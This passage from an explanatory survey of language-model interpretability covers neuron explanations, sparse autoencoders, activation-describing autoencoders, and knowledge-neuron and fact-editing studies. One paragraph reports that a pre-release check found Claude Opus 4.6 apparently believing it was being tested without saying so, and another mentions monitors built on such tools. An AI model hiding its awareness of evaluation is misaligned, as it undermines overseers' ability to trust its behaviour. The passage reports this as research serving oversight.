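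In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested the same explanations more strictly. They first checked whether a neuron activates on all the texts that refer to the concept in its explanation and on no others. They then intervened on the neuron to see whether the model uses it to represent that concept. Even the explanations with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the interventions had little or none of the effect that the explanations implied.

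"All and only" is a demanding standard because a single exception counts against the explanation. Intervening on a neuron may also have little effect if other neurons represent the same concept and compensate. But people use these explanations to predict what a neuron will do on new text, and high error rates make those predictions unreliable.

Better tools have since made more neurons readable. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, writes that by its most generous measure, about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable. According to Hindustan Times, he now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model.

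Cammarata estimates that in the newer Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) have one main function, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent have two related functions, and he does not yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. One case looked like an arbitrary mixture of the letters "pr", encoded web addresses and some Bengali. As quoted by thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, he found that the addresses decoded to "pr" words and the Bengali also translated to "pr" words.

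The 1.7 and 90 per cent figures can't be fairly compared, as thezvi points out. They come from different models and were judged by different standards. The early figure came from automated scoring, while the new ones depend on what counts as a single function. Cammarata describes a neuron that first responded to "iy", then to "diy" and finally to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He counts this as one meaning that developed branches, but predicting the neuron's activations requires knowing about each branch.

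He calls the audit preliminary and acknowledges that the percentages change with the threshold, because weak activations bring in more loosely related material. According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who worked on the Pythia study, objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

These audits weaken the claim that most neurons mix unrelated things at random, but they give less support to the old habit of naming a neuron after its top examples. "Cats and cars" accurately summarized such examples, but finding a better description required images of flames, foxes and snail shells.

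### Features from sparse autoencoders

If superposition is the problem, one answer is to stop reading neurons and look for the directions that the features lie along. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to do this. It describes each activation vector h as a sum of directions dᵢ, each multiplied by a number fᵢ that is zero or positive:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

It can have many more directions than the layer has neurons. Training adjusts it to make the following loss small:

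‖h − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises using many features at once, much like the penalty in the classifier that led to the discovery of the sentiment neuron. In the two-neuron example, a good autoencoder would learn the three directions at 30°, 150° and 270°, and represent a song title as 1 times the first direction and 0 times the others.

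Anthropic researchers tried this in 2023 on a small one-layer language model whose individual neurons were almost impossible to interpret. According to Cammarata, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on their scale, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The features looked far clearer, and other groups soon extracted such features from much larger models.

The autoencoder method addresses superposition, but researchers still have to name the features it learns. According to Feldhus and Kopf, they usually use the technique that Bills and colleagues used for neurons, in which a language model generates a label from the examples that activate a feature most strongly. The weakness that Bolukbasi and colleagues found therefore applies to features too. The dataset affects both which features the autoencoder learns and which examples the label describes.

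Later scrutiny found, as expected, that features' labels did not fully match their behaviour. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives the example of a feature labelled "God" that might also respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God. It adds that different teams obtained different features from the same model.

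Barez and colleagues list this instability among the known failures of sparse autoencoders, along with duplicated features and "absorption", in which a general feature stops responding to cases that a more specific feature covers. The penalty on active features encourages absorption. Suppose the network represents a dog as a + d, where a stands for animals in general, d stands for what is particular to dogs, and the two are perpendicular vectors of length 1. An autoencoder with separate features for a and d has to use both, which incurs a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature along a + d can represent the dog with a penalty of √2 ≈ 1.41. The solution with the smaller penalty leaves an "animal" feature that responds to cats and horses but not to dogs. Its top examples would all be animals, so the label would look right, and only a test of recall would reveal the missing dogs.

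Autoencoder features have also done worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting concepts, in negative results from 2025 cited by Feldhus and Kopf. The comparison favours probes in one respect, because a probe trains on labels for the concept being tested, while an autoencoder trains without them. This makes autoencoders more useful for suggesting which concepts to look for than for deciding whether a given concept is present. Researchers still use them to suggest concepts, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) includes work on a version that averages over whole turns of a conversation.

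### Describing activations instead of naming parts

Another approach is to describe each activation vector separately, without assuming that a neuron or feature means the same thing everywhere. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in words and a second copy to rebuild the vector from the description. The better the rebuilt vector matches the original, the more information the description must contain.

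The researchers used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but did not say so. However, the training rewards only reconstruction and does not require a description to be true or even readable, so a plausible sentence could be wrong in the way that "song neuron" was. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their main findings with other methods, including changes to the prompts.

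By the end of 2026, two leading interpretability groups had moved away from trying to explain whole networks part by part. Google DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, and now concentrates on practical safety problems where it can measure progress. Anthropic's team followed on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim for a full understanding of networks by breaking them into interpretable components, and now favours work that can help with safety within about 6 to 18 months.

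One reason is that investigators increasingly and urgently need to know what a model was representing when it misbehaved, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down and their output reveals less. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has also proved difficult, while translating activations into text has worked better. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a main defence.

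## Knowledge neurons and the editing of facts

Some researchers have tied neurons to single facts, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) identified about four "knowledge neurons" per fact in BERT. It built on a proposal by Geva and colleagues that a transformer's feed-forward layers work like a memory. Each neuron in these layers responds to some pattern in the running total, then adds an output vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to that total. A neuron that responded to "the capital of Ireland" and whose output vector made "Dublin" more probable would act as a stored fact.

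### From prompts to neurons

Dai and colleagues used 27,738 facts with 34 kinds of relation, such as capital or place of birth. Each relation had about nine fill-in-the-blank templates on average, which gave prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". For each prompt, the method gives each of BERT's 36,864 feed-forward neurons an attribution score. Let P(v) be the probability of the right answer when the neuron's activation is held at v, and let a be its normal activation. Then

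score = a ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα.

In practice, the researchers raised the activation from 0 to a in 20 steps and added up how sensitive the answer's probability was to the neuron at each step. The result approximates the integral, which equals P(a) − P(0), the drop in probability from setting the neuron to zero. If the right answer has a probability of 0.30 normally and 0.21 without the neuron, the score is about 0.09.

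A high-scoring neuron might respond to the wording of one prompt instead of the fact. To filter out such neurons, the team first kept those that scored at least 20 per cent of a prompt's highest score, then kept only those that passed this test for more than 70 per cent of a fact's prompts. They adjusted the 70 per cent threshold until each relation averaged two to five neurons per fact. Because the team chose this range, the final average of 4.13 is not evidence that BERT uses about four neurons per fact.

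The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts shared 1.23 neurons on average if they had the same relation, and only 0.09 if they had different relations. When the team instead scored each neuron by its activation, the averages were 2.85 and 1.92.

### Suppression, amplification and rewriting

Dai and colleagues then changed the neurons and measured the effect on BERT's answers. The comparison neurons in the first two rows are those with the highest activations, and those in the third row are random.

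| Change to the neurons | Measure | Knowledge neurons | Comparison neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations set to zero | Probability of the right answer | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Activations doubled | Probability of the right answer | +31.17% | −1.27% |
| Output vectors rewritten | New answer ranked first | 34.4% | 0% |

The first two rows give relative changes, so a probability of 0.50 would fall to about 0.35, and BERT might well still give the right answer. Some fall was to be expected, because the attribution score measures how much the probability drops when a neuron is set to zero.

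The team rewrote a fact by subtracting the old answer's word vector from each knowledge neuron's output vector and adding eight times the new answer's word vector. Random neurons are a weak comparison, like the random directions in the sentiment tests, because a nearly inactive neuron has little effect whatever its output vector contains.

The neurons also responded to text from the web, with an average activation of 0.485 when the text mentioned both halves of a fact and 0.019 when it mentioned only the first half. But the team had blanked out the answer in the texts with both halves and a random word in the others, so the neurons may partly have responded to the kind of word that was missing.

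### Influence and storage

These tests show that the neurons influence BERT's answers. Dai and colleagues' hypothesis that the feed-forward layers store the facts needs more evidence, because a neuron can influence an answer without storing the fact.

Suppose a model is completing "The capital of France is". The rest of the network gives "Paris" a score of 2, "Berlin" 0 and "beautiful" 2, and one neuron adds 1 to the score of every city. The model converts scores to probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the total, so the probability of "Paris" is

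with the neuron: e³ / (e³ + e¹ + e²) ≈ 0.67

without it: e² / (e² + e⁰ + e²) ≈ 0.47.

Setting the neuron to zero lowers the probability by about 30 per cent, close to the average fall in BERT, and doubling its activation raises the probability to 0.79. The neuron passes both tests, but it has the same effect on Berlin as on Paris. The information about which city is France's capital comes from the rest of the network.

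Dai and colleagues found that facts with the same relation, such as the capitals of different countries, shared few neurons. This rules out a neuron that promotes all city names, but not one that makes "Paris" more probable in any context. If a neuron stored the fact that Paris is the capital of France, changing that neuron should also affect the model's responses to other wordings of the fact and to questions that follow from it. Changes elsewhere in the network should be less effective at editing the fact.

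### The same procedure applied to grammar

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the procedure to look for neurons behind grammatical patterns. Each of their prompts left out a word such as "those" in "Carl cures those horses", where "that" would be ungrammatical.

In BERT, the procedure picked out one neuron for all the nouns paired with "these" or "those", and another for most of those paired with "this" or "that". Setting the plural neuron to zero made "two", "both" and "several" less probable, although the search had not used these words. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which usually comes before plural nouns but is also correct before a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues concluded that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

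These patterns were about as concentrated in a few neurons as facts were, and in the same upper layers, according to the measures Dai and colleagues used. The same layers could store both, so this does not refute the claim about facts. The size of the effects is a bigger problem. Suppressing the neurons reversed BERT's choice between the grammatical and ungrammatical word in at most 5.2 per cent of cases. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite earlier tests in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer between 1.66 and 47.86 per cent of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

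### Questions that follow from an edited fact

Niu and colleagues also tested whether an edit carries over to logically related statements. They used ROME, a method that changes the weights of a whole feed-forward layer instead of a few neurons. For example, after editing a model to give Rome as Canada's capital, they checked whether it was more likely to complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada" than with "Italy". After changing a philosopher's field to linguistics, they checked whether the model would call him a linguist.

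| Successful edits (%) | GPT-2 XL | LLaMA-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Edited statement | 96–100 | 100 |
| Reversed statement | 24–25 | 33–34 |
| Related word | 52 | 58 |

The reversed statement is a harsh test because the edit does not remove the fact that Rome is the capital of Italy, so the model has two competing answers. The related word is a fairer test, and the edits still failed on it almost half the time. Niu and colleagues argue that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns", not knowledge. However, an edit can fail because the method is crude, even if it targets the right place. These results show that ROME does not replace a fact as a whole, but they are weaker evidence about where the original fact was stored.

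### Where a fact is traced and where an edit works

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether edits work best in the layers where a fact appears to be stored. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly.

To locate each fact, they used causal tracing. They added random noise to the subject of the prompt, which usually made the model fail, then restored the original activations in five adjacent feed-forward layers and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned:

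tracing effect = (P restored − P noised) / (P intact − P noised).

For a prompt about which city the Space Needle is in, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 with the prompt intact and 0.001 with noise. If restoring some layers raised it to 0.462, the effect would be 0.5.

The team then used ROME to insert a false answer at different layers. At layer 6, the method's default, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

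ROME's average success was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because tracing also explained little when Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

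They do not conclude that tracing is wrong, because an edit in one layer may override information from others. The best place to change an answer may therefore not be where the model stores the fact. They list Dai and colleagues' study among those that used edits to confirm where a fact is stored, though their own experiments tested layers, not single neurons.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) found the same problem with truthfulness and attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Wang and Veitch used probes to choose 16 of a model's 1,024 heads. The best edit they could find at those heads made the model's answers about as truthful as fine-tuning across all the heads. But edits at 16 random heads often worked just as well, and when they edited single heads chosen at random, 5 of the 24 they tried did too. A successful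 edit therefore gave little or no evidence that the chosen heads were special.

Someone who only wants to change a model's behaviour may just need neurons that influence it, even if the knowledge is stored elsewhere. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026), for example, uses Dai and colleagues' attribution method to find neurons related to knowledge of social bias, then strengthens them to make the model less biased.

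Many researchers still defend the broader claim that feed-forward layers are a place where models store facts. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) describes the probing and editing studies as strong empirical evidence for this claim. The results of Hase and colleagues weaken the evidence from editing, but a fact could be spread across a layer rather than stored in a few of its neurons.

### Different wordings, different neurons

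Dai and colleagues' filter assumes that different wordings of a fact share the same neurons. *Knowledge Localization* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested this by calculating what share of each fact's neurons appeared for more than one wording. If three wordings gave the neurons {A, B}, {B, C} and {D}, only B would count, so the share would be 1/4.

In LLaMA3-8b, three different methods of finding neurons all classified the same 77 per cent of facts as inconsistent. These facts scored about 0.03 on average, and even the facts classified as consistent averaged only 0.16 to 0.19.

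For the inconsistent facts, erasing the neurons for one wording scored 0.34 for success on that wording but only 0.04 on the others. Chen and colleagues propose that knowledge neurons belong to a query rather than a fact, and that the model's attention selects which neurons to use.

A defender of knowledge neurons can appeal to redundancy, as Lee and colleagues did for emotion neurons. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) describes earlier work on "degenerate" knowledge neurons, which are separate groups of neurons that can each express the same fact.

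Chen and colleagues also erased the neurons for all of a fact's wordings together, which provides a partial check. In LLaMA3-8b, this raised the score on other wordings from 0.04 to 0.40, as expected if there was redundancy. But it also roughly doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text, which suggests that many of these neurons were polysemantic.

### Routing neurons and entity cells

Two studies from April 2026 support different conclusions. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) applied Dai and colleagues' attribution method to the last layer of GPT-2 Small. Eight neurons were among the 20 highest-scoring for at least 16 of 20 factual prompts, although the prompts were about different facts. Setting each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. Balogh concludes that these neurons route information from other parts of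 the network, and that a high attribution score shows that a neuron influences the answer, not that it stores the fact.

The repeated neurons are good evidence that the layer does not store separate facts. The rise in probability is harder to interpret, because setting a single neuron with a positive score to zero should lower the probability. The neurons may have interacted, or the ranking may have included neurons with large negative scores. Balogh tested only a few prompts on one small model, and the results do not show whether the neurons in BERT store facts.

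In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) partly restore the case for single neurons, but for people and places instead of facts. They looked for neurons that responded strongly and consistently to one name across prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". For 99 per cent of 200 well-known names, the neuron in Qwen2.5-7B that best fit this description was in the first six of 28 layers.

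Multiplying the activation of Barack Obama's neuron by −3 lowered the model's score for recalling facts about him from 1 to 0.123, while its score for Trump stayed at 0.996. The researchers found a similar selective loss for 131 of the 200 neurons. A negative multiplier reverses the neuron's contribution to the running total rather than just removing it.

Yona and colleagues also replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", set the activations at the X to their average over all the names, and activated one neuron. They used 109 questions for which the model had ranked a right answer among its top five guesses when it saw the real name. The model again ranked a right answer in its top five for 63.3 per cent of these questions with the replaced name's neuron, compared with 1.8 per cent with another name's neuron. They chose the strength of the activation separately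 for each name, which inflates the result, but the gap is very large.

They describe these neurons as access points to facts spread through the network. One neuron can bring back several facts about Obama, as an index entry leads to several pages, so it need not contain any of them. Most aliases and misspellings of Obama's name led to the same neuron, which suggests that it identifies the person rather than a string of letters. But Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid also shared a neuron, so a neuron does not always identify a single entity. The effects were weaker and less consistent in most of the other models tested.
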